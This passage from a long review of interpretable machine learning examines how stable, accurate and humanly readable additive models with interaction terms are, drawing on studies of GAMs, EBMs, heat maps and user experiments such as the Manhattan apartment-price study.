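A posterior interval shows the ambiguity. Suppose the coefficient of z1z2 is 1, with a standard error of 0.3 when z1z2 is the only product in the model. Adding z1z3 raises the standard error to 0.69, if the prior has little influence. The coefficient is then only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, below the cut-off of 2.59 that Agrawal and colleagues use. But the sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of just 0.31. The data therefore show clearly that the first mutation interacts with the second or the third, but not which one. Separate intervals for each coefficient do not show this. Readers need the joint distribution, which is harder to read and can take a long time to compute. Zhong,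 Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, gave up on one Bayesian method because it needed at least six hours.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

All these remedies take the model's form as given. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared different ways of fitting additive models without interactions on ten datasets. The four best methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one. Yet on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, a spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a boosted model that picked the most useful feature at each step showed none. In a model fitted by another method, the length of a defendant's stay had no effect on risk, while in the spline model risk rose steeply with it.

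A short list of features is easier to read, as premise 2 requires, but it can be worse evidence about which features matter. The greedy boosted model can predict well without race because other features carry much of the same information. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can hide a bias this way. An ordinary EBM showed larger effects of race and sex because it fits the features in turn, which lets each one contribute. Sparsity also increased error more for small groups. In data on incomes, the greedy model's overall loss (a measure of error) was 5% higher than the EBM's, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

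Chang and colleagues also created artificial outcomes from known curves. Each method tended to do best when a model of its own kind had generated the data. The tree-based methods showed a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth.

Zhong and colleagues examined disagreement among models of a single type. They approximated the "Rashomon set", the set of all sparse additive models with penalized error close to the minimum, for example within 1%. When the steps in the curves stay at fixed positions, this set is roughly an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients, so a computer can quickly draw thousands of models from it. One model of deaths in intensive care had a sudden drop in risk at one value of the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen. Of 10,000 models drawn from the set, 7,012 had a drop at that point, and some of the others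 had a rise. Only about one patient in 8,000 had a value near that point, so the size and even the direction of the jump hardly affected the error.

Other conclusions held across the whole set. For example, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model of diabetes, which is a much stronger finding than its rank in any single model.

Both papers studied only main effects. Interactions are probably less certain, because a heat map splits the same patients into more groups. With ten bins per feature, each bin of a curve contains a tenth of the patients on average, while each cell of a heat map contains a hundredth.

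### Whether kernel models and tree ensembles escape the problem

A kernel model partly avoids this problem. As the earlier example with a third mutation showed, a polynomial kernel spreads an interaction across similar products instead of selecting one. With a ridge penalty of 0.5, the coefficients for z1z2 and z1z3 are 0.48 and 0.31 in sample A, and 0.34 and 0.43 in sample B. Each changes by less than 0.15 between the samples, whereas the lasso's coefficients changed by about half a unit. Spreading the interaction makes the coefficients more stable, but it also gives the irrelevant third mutation a sizeable interaction in both samples, so the coefficients can't be used to identify the right mutation.

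Tree ensembles fall in between. A greedy tree must split on one of the two mutations, much as the lasso must choose one product. A random forest averages over many trees, which spreads the interaction over both mutations. This makes the predictions steadier, but the extracted interactions still don't show which mutation is responsible. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that found ranges of feature importance across equally good decision trees and random forests, so the ambiguity is not limited to additive models.

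More flexible models can also miss the right interactions. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning* tested neural networks that represent interactions as a graph, with lines between interacting features. On artificial data with known interactions, the networks recovered the true lines at a rate close to chance.

Kernel models and tree ensembles thus don't remove the uncertainty, and most users never see it because they don't extract the interaction terms. An explicit model lists its interactions, so an expert can object to a questionable one. But the list looks definite. In sample B, the coefficient of z1z2 is 0, and nothing in the list shows that a few more viruses could have reversed the result.

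### How much accuracy low-order models give up

The accuracy of explicit models matters to premise 5 because a model that misses much of the pattern in the data may not be a reliable guide to it. Rudin thinks explicit models usually lose little accuracy on tabular data. Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, make the strong claim that sparse additive models perform essentially as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets.

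Several comparisons support this. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, an EBM without any interactions had an average AUC of 0.866. Boosted trees of depth three, which can represent three-way interactions, had the same average, and random forests had 0.855. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. GAMs can still do worse on particular datasets. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the EBM was clearly worse at predicting deaths in intensive care, with an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.847 for the boosted trees and 0.860 for the random forest.

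How much pairwise terms help varies widely. Koike compared EBMs with and without them against XGBoost, all at their default settings.

| Task and measure | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, error | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| California house prices, error | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality, error | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| High or low income, AUC | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
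| Diabetes, AUC | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

For income and diabetes, interactions made almost no difference, so readers would not need heat maps of them. For house prices, adding pairwise interactions reduced the EBM's error by 16%, to about the same as XGBoost's. For bicycle rentals, adding them halved the EBM's error, but XGBoost's was still 18% lower.

However, the EBM with pairs had many terms. Its default setting allows five pairs per feature, or 65 of the 78 possible pairs for the 13 features in the rental data. Koike's model is much easier to read, with 15 terms that each form a single hill or valley over two features. Its error on the rentals was 66.0, far lower than with curves alone but a third higher than the EBM with pairs. On house prices, its error was 0.589, slightly worse than the EBM with curves only. Much of the evidence that explicit models are accurate therefore comes from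 models that would have trouble satisfying premise 2.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, but compares interpretable models only with each other. EBMs ranked first in regression. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and the lasso with polynomial terms, the closest method there to a written list of interactions. In a direct comparison, symbolic regression's accuracy did not differ significantly from the EBM's. The lasso with polynomial terms predicted better than purely linear models but had many more terms. It also dropped in the ranking when the researchers trained models without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested them on that quarter, so a product term fitted to ordinary cases may predict unusual ones poorly. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and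 one simple method did poorly, but the methods otherwise overlapped too much for a stable ranking.

Other evidence is less favorable to Rudin's view. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 classification datasets. A simple model, such as a small tree or a short linear formula, was as accurate as a black box on almost 70% of them, but not on the rest. These models were simpler than a GA2M, which might have closed some of the gaps. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that EBMs did well among interpretable models, both with and without pairwise interactions, but it states that additive models "often fall short in predictive power" compared with more complex ones. Its own solution is a transformer, a type of neural network, that shows users the main effects but, unlike an explicit interaction model, hides the interactions.

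Small gaps in accuracy call for some caution because results differ between studies. The insurance pricing website Burning Cost (2026) describes a review of 143 papers in which 76% to 97% of the variation in relative accuracy depended on which paper made the comparison. How carefully a team tunes each model may matter more than the type of model.

Tabular foundation models, a newer competitor, are large networks trained in advance on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Neither Koike nor Chang and colleagues included one, so their results don't show how much less accurate an explicit model is than a foundation model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses foundation models to choose the interactions for an additive model.

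### Which data need higher orders

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. It attributes their worse results on other datasets to the dominance of high-order interactions. Images, sound and video are extreme examples of such data, since a single pixel means little without its neighbors. Very noisy data favor simple models because complex ones have more ways to fit the noise.

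A low-order model can fit a high-order interaction well. Suppose a virus is resistant only if it carries three particular mutations, each of which occurs independently in half of all viruses. Main effects and pairwise interactions can explain about 86% of the variance in resistance. If resistance requires ten such mutations, they explain only about 5%. If resistance instead depends on whether the number of mutations is odd or even, they explain none of the variance, even with three mutations.

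### Exact lists from inaccurate models

The three-mutation case also shows how an exact description of a model can mislead. Let resistance be 8 when all three mutations are present and 0 otherwise. The best model without a three-way term is

1 − 2x1 − 2x2 − 2x3 + 4x1x2 + 4x1x3 + 4x2x3

| Mutations present | True resistance | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Any one | 0 | −1 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 |
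| All three | 8 | 7 |

A virologist would read from this list that each mutation alone lowers resistance by 2 and that each pair has an interaction of 4. These coefficients describe the model exactly, and it explains 86% of the variance. But in the viruses, resistance changes only when all three mutations are present. More data would not fix the error, because the model allows only pairwise interactions. A deeper tree ensemble could represent the true rule, and anyone who extracted its terms would find a three-way interaction.

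A less restricted model is therefore worth fitting even if nobody intends to use it. If it predicts clearly better, the explicit model has probably left something out, and the remaining terms in the explicit model may have absorbed part of its effect. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and moving to complex ones only if the gain in accuracy is significant and relevant. A gain too small to matter for predictions may still be relevant to a scientist, since the three-way term in this example accounts for only 14% of the variance.

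Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that the listed interactions do describe the data. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* (Clark et al., 2025) studies suppression, in which a feature unrelated to the outcome gets a large coefficient because it cancels noise in another feature. For example, a blood test might measure the protein that causes a disease plus an error that depends on the laboratory's temperature. A model that also has a thermometer reading can subtract the error and predict perfectly. Temperature then has a large negative coefficient, and someone who reads the list might wrongly conclude that a warm laboratory protects patients from the disease.

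A pattern in the data may come from how the records were prepared rather than from the patients. Chang and colleagues found a sharp drop in the risk of death at a PF ratio of 332 and traced it to missing values that had been filled in with the average, which was 332. Hospitals usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, so the patients with filled-in values had a lower risk. The EBM correctly showed the drop in the records. The spline model was too smooth to show it, so it underestimated the risk for patients with real measurements between 300 and 600.

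## Whether people can read coefficients and interaction plots

Premise 6 is that people who see a model's interactions understand it better and make better decisions with it. Understanding is easier to test than decision quality. Researchers show people coefficients or plots, then ask what the model will do or what the plot means.

### What a coefficient of 1.61 does to a risk

The simplest explicit classifier is a logistic regression without interactions, which adds its terms in log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who work with models professionally can predict such a model's behavior from its coefficients.

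Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, and a model that labels anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more as high-risk. Both know that one feature has a coefficient of 1.61 and want to know what happens if that feature goes up by one unit.

| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds, which are risk ÷ (1 − risk) | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds multiplied by 5, because e^1.61 is about 5 | 0.556 | 1.667 |
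| New risk, which is odds ÷ (1 + odds) | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The same coefficient of 1.61 raises Alice's risk by 0.26 and Bob's by 0.38, and only Bob becomes high-risk. A reader couldn't tell this from the coefficient alone.

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. This amounts to dividing every coefficient by about 5.2, so 1.61 becomes 0.31. Raising the feature by one unit then adds 0.31 to anyone's risk, unless the risk reaches a limit. The line also changes the starting risks slightly, to 0.08 for Alice and 0.29 for Bob, so their risks rise to 0.39 and 0.60, and again only Bob becomes high-risk.

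They sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, their own employer, and analyzed 36 responses. Each question showed a logistic model with two features next to its linearized version. Participants saw the coefficients, one input, both outputs and a change to one of the features. They had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by about how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know"). They saw three training examples before the six test questions.

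The share of correct answers to questions about size was 23 to 50 percentage points higher for the linearized models (a 95% confidence interval). The share for questions about direction was only 3 to 16 points higher, because the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in either model. For the logistic models, the most common answer about size was "don't know", and few answers were right. Even so, participants most often said that neither type of model was easier to use, while thirteen found the linearized models easier and one preferred the logistic models.

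The survey did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, so they could not simply apply the right formula. Most of them could probably have found the answers with the formula and a calculator. The result shows that skilled people cannot read the size of an effect from logistic coefficients at a glance, although calling a model "interpretable" often seems to imply that they can.

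Linearizing reduced accuracy only slightly, lowering the AUC by at most about 0.003 across the credit and bankruptcy datasets. But it turns any risk below about 7% into 0 and any risk above about 93% into 1. With two of the model types, about 80% of the predictions on data from the lender Lending Club became 0 or 1. A doctor could not use such a model to tell a 1% risk from a 6% risk.

None of the models in the survey contained an interaction. Adding one would make the task harder, because the effect of an interaction on a person's probability depends on their starting probability. This difficulty comes from the log-odds scale, not from the model's explicit form, and boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up log-odds too. The function in the running example avoids the problem because it predicts resistance directly.

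### Heat maps

GA2Ms and EBMs show their interactions mainly as heat maps. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical training in AI. The interviewers explained cards showing twelve forms of explanation, for tasks such as estimating a house price or the risk of diabetes, and asked which would be useful. All the participants intuitively understood a bar chart of how much each feature mattered, and they liked curves for single features. Only a few could correctly interpret the heat map of two features. The evidence is informal, since this was an interview about mock-ups rather than a test, but participants had trouble with the heat map even though an interviewer was there to answer questions.

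These participants found the standard display for an explicit interaction harder to understand than some explanations closer to the other model families. They readily understood a list of similar past cases, but were confused when the cases had different outcomes. One participant called a decision tree "the most logical one". Kernel models and tree ensembles are still not easy to read, because a kernel model can give a similar case a negative weight and an ensemble has hundreds of trees.

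One participant objected that a curve for house size is misleading, because a 1,000-square-foot house built a decade ago can cost much more than a house twice as large built in 1980. Jin and colleagues count this as a complaint about missing interactions, but separate effects of size and age could produce those prices without any interaction. Recognizing that several features matter is much easier than recognizing whether one changes the effect of another.

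Hood, Graber and Brase (2020), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, tested whether students could make that distinction. They gave undergraduates a short tutorial on main effects and interactions, then showed them 48 graphs, each with two features and an outcome. For each graph, the students chose between main effects only, an interaction only, both, and neither, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table shows the approximate rates of correct answers for a typical student, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

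| Type of graph | Neither | Main effects only | Interaction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot with colored points | 63% | 59% | 31% | 33% |
| Contour plot | 68% | 54% | 27% | 27% |
| Fixed 3D plot | 68% | 33% | 35% | 27% |
| 3D plot that students could rotate | 65% | 51% | 26% | 31% |

The contour plot, which shows the outcome as color over a grid of the two features, is the plot most like a GA2M's heat map. Students did barely better than guessing when the contour plot contained an interaction. These figures may overstate how well students read the plots, because the analysis covered 128 students and excluded eleven who scored no better than chance overall.

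Professionals have trouble too. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, built a tool that starts with a curve for one feature and redraws it for a narrower group each time the user adds another feature. For example, it can show bicycle rentals by hour, then by hour on weekends, then by hour on winter weekends. An optional view separates the main effect of the added feature from its interaction. For the running function, f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, with all four viruses equally common, a user would go through these steps:

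1. The first curve shows average resistance without and with the first mutation, which is 2.5 and 7.5.
2. Restricting it to viruses with the second mutation gives 3 and 10.
3. The second mutation raises average resistance by 1.5, so its main effect alone would move the first curve to 4 and 9.
4. The differences between the actual curve and the shifted one, −1 and 1, are the interaction.

Five machine learning experts tried the tool. All of them quickly understood a curve for a subgroup, and with some help they could follow several added features. They all struggled with the view that isolates the interaction, though three eventually felt they understood it. They rated the tool as a whole highly. Five people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but these five struggled even though they were experts and had a researcher guiding them.

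Readers of a purified GA2M don't have to do the subtraction in the last step, because the heat map already contains the −1 and the 1. They also don't have to detect whether an interaction exists, as Hood and her colleagues' students had to, because the model lists it. But to find what the second mutation does to a particular virus, they have to combine that mutation's curve with the heat map. The curve rises by 3. The heat map subtracts 2 from that rise in viruses without the first mutation and adds 2 in viruses with it, so the second mutation adds either 1 or 5.

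### Two lines on a graph

When one feature is a yes-or-no variable, a plot with two lines can replace the heat map, as in Echarghaoui and Tibshirani's HIV model. Novices often misread these plots as well. In *The Effect of Gestalt Laws of Perceptual Organization*, Ali and Peebles (2013) asked 42 psychology students to think aloud while explaining six graphs each. Every graph showed how two factors, each with two levels, affected an outcome. Half the students saw line graphs and half saw bar graphs of the same data. In the line-graph group, 62% of students misinterpreted at least half of their graphs, compared with 24% in the bar-graph group.

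The most common mistake with line graphs was to ignore the factor on the horizontal axis. In a plot of the running function, a reader who makes this mistake sees the higher line for viruses with the second mutation and concludes that this mutation raises resistance. The conclusion is true, but the reader has missed the interaction, which the plot is meant to show.

### How many features people can combine

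Higher-order interactions are even harder to understand. People usually handle a complicated problem by splitting it into parts, which doesn't work for an interaction because each feature's effect depends on all the others. In the running function, a reader finds the interaction by comparing the first mutation's two effects, 3 and 7, which differ by 4. With a third mutation, the reader has to do this once for viruses without it and once for viruses with it, then compare the results. If the two interactions are 4 and 1, the three-way interaction is −3. A four-way interaction requires comparing 16 outputs.

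Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can interpret at once. The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting this type of data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). They looked at graphs of invented interactions among two to five variables and completed sentences describing them. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance with five-way interactions. "I kept losing information," one of them said. Halford and colleagues conclude that people can process about four variables at most.

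These results support the decision to stop at pairs in a GA2M and cast doubt on whether people can read long interaction terms. A product of four features coded 0 and 1 may be an exception, because it adds its coefficient only when all four are present, and a reader can treat "all four present" as one idea, whereas the graphs in the experiment had to be read as a whole. But to work out the effect of a single feature, the reader must still check the other three and any smaller terms that contain that feature.

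In its announcement of the study, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. Many of the errors that Ali and Peebles recorded fit this description because the students read a graph of three variables as if it had only two.

### Kinks, chunks and new concepts

A plot's shape also affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, fitted three types of GAM to 20 real datasets and selected 144 of the resulting curves. They removed the labels and asked 57 people to rate, from 1 to 9, the mental effort each curve required. All 57 had passed a test of reading line graphs, which another 26 recruits failed.

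The best predictor of a curve's average rating was its number of kinks, meaning the points where it changes from rising to falling or the reverse. The formula is

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The logarithm of the number of kinks explains 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The number of kinks itself explains 73.2%, because each additional kink matters less than the one before. Three models of the same feature produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, which have predicted efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1, so the choice of fitting method can make a large difference to the reader's effort.

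The 86.4% figure describes averages over at least a dozen people per curve, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. When participants chose the harder of two curves, the formula's prediction matched their choice 75% of the time. Perceived effort also differs from understanding, although Kruschel and colleagues report a preliminary finding that more people made mistakes when reading values from curves with higher predicted effort. The study tested only single-feature curves. A heat map can have ridges and hollows in two directions, so a count of kinks would probably understate its difficulty, which makes Koike's restriction of each pairwise term to a single hill or valley look sensible.

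COGAM, by Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), measures the load a GAM places on its reader by the number of "visual chunks", the stretches of a curve between changes of direction. It reduces this load by combining the GAM's curves with the straight lines of a sparse linear model. Visual chunks explained 85.7% of the variance in the ratings that Kruschel and colleagues collected, almost as much as kinks did.

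Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested written rules instead of plots. People used the rules to work out a system's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would affect the answer. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated mentions of the same variable did, across tasks and subject areas. The length of a list is therefore an incomplete measure of its difficulty. A model with ten main effects may be much easier to read than a ten-term model with five interactions, because the reader has to build a concept such as "has both mutations" from two others.

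### Could training or better displays help?

A GA2M differs from a plain additive model by including interactions, which are the part people read worst. The students may have read them poorly because they lacked practice and the plots were badly designed.

Practice helps people read interaction plots. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, gave similar graphs to 42 academics in psychology and cognitive science. Unlike novices, these experts did as well with line graphs as with bar graphs. They needed a little over a minute per graph on average, and those with line graphs often recognized an interaction immediately from crossing lines.

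Even so, their interpretations were often incomplete. Six of the eight graphs showed both a main effect and an interaction, but the experts mentioned both in only 21% of the trials with line graphs and 26% with bar graphs. One expert correctly found a main effect and an interaction in 43 seconds but also reported a second main effect that wasn't there. These people had studied or taught factorial experiments for years, which few doctors or loan officers have done. The academics in Halford and colleagues' study were also experienced, and they still guessed at five-way interactions.

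Some redesigns of the graph can help novices read values correctly. Ali and Peebles first connected the ends of the lines to the horizontal axis with dashed lines. With this design, 40% of students misread at least half the graphs, compared with 60% for ordinary line graphs, but with only 40 students the difference could be due to chance. They then gave each value on the horizontal axis its own color and used the same color for the matching points, which reduced the share from 55% to 15%. The colors helped students read the values, but no student in any of the three experiments identified a main effect or an interaction as such.

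It may be more promising to show one feature's effect at different values of the other than to show the interaction separately. "The first mutation adds 3 without the second and 7 with it" contains all the information in 3x1 + 4x1x2, and readers don't need a color scale to understand it. The conditional curves in the bicycle paper take the same approach. The experts who tried FINCH also understood curves for subgroups quickly, and had trouble only when the tool separated out the interaction.

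This works best when each feature interacts with few others. The HIV model has four pairs among 69 mutations, so a few such sentences would cover every interaction. In the GA2M of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day interacts with seven other features. Even if each of those had only two values, a complete description would need 128 curves for the hour. Besides shortening the list of interactions, sparsity can therefore reduce the number of conditions readers have to attach to each effect.

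A program can compute the 3 and the 7 from any model by changing one mutation at a time, so tree ensembles and kernel models could use the same display. None of these experiments compared people given an explicit model with people given a kernel model or tree ensemble that computes the same function, so the poor results for heat maps do not show that people would understand the other models better. A heat map shows the interaction, though people may misread it. A bar chart of Shapley values is easy to read, but it can look exactly the same for a model with no interaction, so readers cannot detect an interaction from it.

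## Whether explicit models improve trust, error detection and decisions

Reading a plot correctly has practical value only if it improves what the reader does next. The second half of premise 6 is that people who see a model's interactions make better decisions. To do so, they need warranted trust, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Felt trust, meaning how confident people say they are, can rise without their decisions improving.

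### Finding an error by reading the model

The best-known example of people finding a dangerous error by reading a model is the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. Asthma lowered the model's predicted risk of death because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because if the test patients come from the same hospitals, a model that treats asthma as protective predicts their deaths better than one that doesn't. Catching it required someone who could see the effect and knew enough medicine to question it.

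The case is weaker evidence for explicit interaction models than it first appears. The asthma effect is a main effect, so an additive model without any interactions would have shown it too. An explained tree ensemble could also have shown it. A standard method called partial dependence sets asthma to "present" for every patient, averages the model's predictions, repeats this with "absent" and compares the two averages. It works for any model. (Simply comparing the average predictions for patients with and without asthma is a poorer check. If the asthmatic patients were younger, they would have a lower predicted risk for an ordinary reason.)

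Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, recovered hidden patterns from neural networks trained on the same pneumonia data. They trained an additive model, which has one curve per feature, to imitate a network's outputs. As a check, they gave one network measurements that medical experts had grouped into bands, such as normal, mild fever and high fever for temperature. The additive model received only the original measurements, but its curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate had steps at the experts' boundaries. The method needs only a model's outputs, so it would also work on a tree ensemble.

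The explicit model has the advantage that users see the asthma graph without having to request it. Users of a tree ensemble often see only a ranking of features by average absolute Shapley value, which doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk and gives little weight to rare features. For example, a feature that changes the log-odds by 0.4 has an average of 0.2 if half of all patients have it, but only 0.07 if a tenth do. An EBM also sorts its terms by how much they vary over the data, so a rare condition could be far down that list too, but a doctor can read all 46 graphs and ten heat maps.

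One success does not show how often inspection works. To find out, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted errors in an income dataset and watched eleven data scientists explore a model trained on it. Six used a GAM with one curve per feature, fitted with the InterpretML software, and five used boosted trees with SHAP plots. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904.

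| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands for weekly working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to suggest how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

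Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet the participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The first problem is similar to the one that Chang and colleagues found by reading an EBM of intensive care data. Kaur and colleagues had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Some participants saw the jump and explained it away. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user concluded that nothing was wrong because the plot agreed with averages in the data, but this check could not have revealed an error in the data itself.

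A visible term helps most when the reader already knows roughly what it should look like. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so a graph that shows the opposite stands out to them, but few people have equally firm expectations about the incomes of 38-year-olds. Readers are less likely to know what to expect from an interaction than from a main effect.

### Overriding a wrong prediction

Most users never study the whole model. They deal with one case at a time and have to decide whether to accept each prediction. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases. A user overrides 20 of its answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones. The user corrects eight errors but introduces twelve, so the number of correct answers falls to 86. Overriding improves the results only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

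Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether visible coefficients help people choose those cases. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and recorded their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in Manhattan with the help of a linear regression. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two features or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was

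price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000 because it has no interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the formula gives $1,190,000, but the apartment sold for $649,000.

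Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that this is an example of what decision researchers call the "broken leg problem". A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a person has a leg in a cast should ignore its prediction for that person. The participants could see the number of bedrooms, so they had enough information to reject the price.

The table shows the main comparisons. The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the differences, measured in standard errors, and a difference of about 2 or more is statistically significant.

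| Experiment | People | Predicting the model's output | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Rejecting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Visible two-feature model best (12.1) | No clear difference (0.7) | Visible coefficients worse (3.0) |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Visible two-feature model best (10.4) | No clear difference (0.5) | Visible coefficients worse (4.2) |
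| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not tested | No clear difference (0.9) | No clear difference (0.2) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | Not tested | Not tested | Visible coefficients worse (3.7) |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | Not tested | Not tested | No difference (0.0) |

People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting the model's output, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people whose eight-feature model was hidden. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model. In the first two experiments, people who saw coefficients were worse at rejecting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment.

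The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their own estimate toward the model's. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. This shift again did not differ significantly between the short visible model and the long hidden one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible coefficients might make errors harder to catch. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's output before giving their own price, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who knew the formula guessed high. Those who didn't apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which pulled their own estimates in the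 right direction. The second possible reason is information overload, since people studying coefficients may pay less attention to the apartment.

In the third experiment, people estimated the price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. This fits both explanations. The fourth experiment separated them better by removing the guessing step and warning half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients still did worse, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation.

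The warning removed the difference for the apartment in the table. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the difference fell from 3.5 standard errors to 1.6, so part of it may have remained. These results are consistent with information overload but do not prove it, because the warning told people exactly what to look for and might have helped them whatever their reason for missing the problem.

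In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but the result is consistent with premise 2, that a list has to be short to be useful.

The same coefficients helped the researchers design the odd apartments. They read the formula and noticed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Explicit terms may therefore be more useful to someone who examines a model before anyone uses it than to someone pricing one apartment. The examiner could identify the kinds of cases the model is likely to get wrong, and the software could then warn users about them.

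These experiments compared visible coefficients with hidden ones, not a linear model with an explained tree ensemble. The participants were lay people, and an expert with a strong incentive to get the price right might look more carefully.

### Which models people understand better

Kaur and colleagues came closest to directly comparing an explicit model with an explained tree ensemble. After observing the eleven data scientists, they surveyed 197 others, showing each person one of the same two models, either the GAM or the boosted trees with SHAP.

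The GAM group answered more of the four factual questions about the plots correctly than the SHAP group, was more confident that it understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. About half of each group saw explanations in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Among those people, GAM users had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. This favors the GAM, since its users' trust responded more to a sign that something was wrong. But the choice of tool had no significant effect on whether people mentioned a suspicion or on how ready for use they thought the model was.

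The study compared two software packages as well as two kinds of model. One of the eleven data scientists complained that a SHAP plot needed "some sort of calipers" to read, a criticism of the graphics rather than of boosted trees. Running SHAP on the GAM would have separated the effect of the model from that of the display, but the computation took too long. The researchers included Nori, the lead author of the paper on InterpretML, the package that produced the GAM plots. The GAM also had no interactions, so the result favors an additive model over boosted trees explained with SHAP but provides little evidence about GA2Ms.

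In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues found no such advantage for interpretable models. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school workers saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the real estate workers saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person worked with one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without SHAP plots. Participants had to anticipate the model's prediction for a given student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

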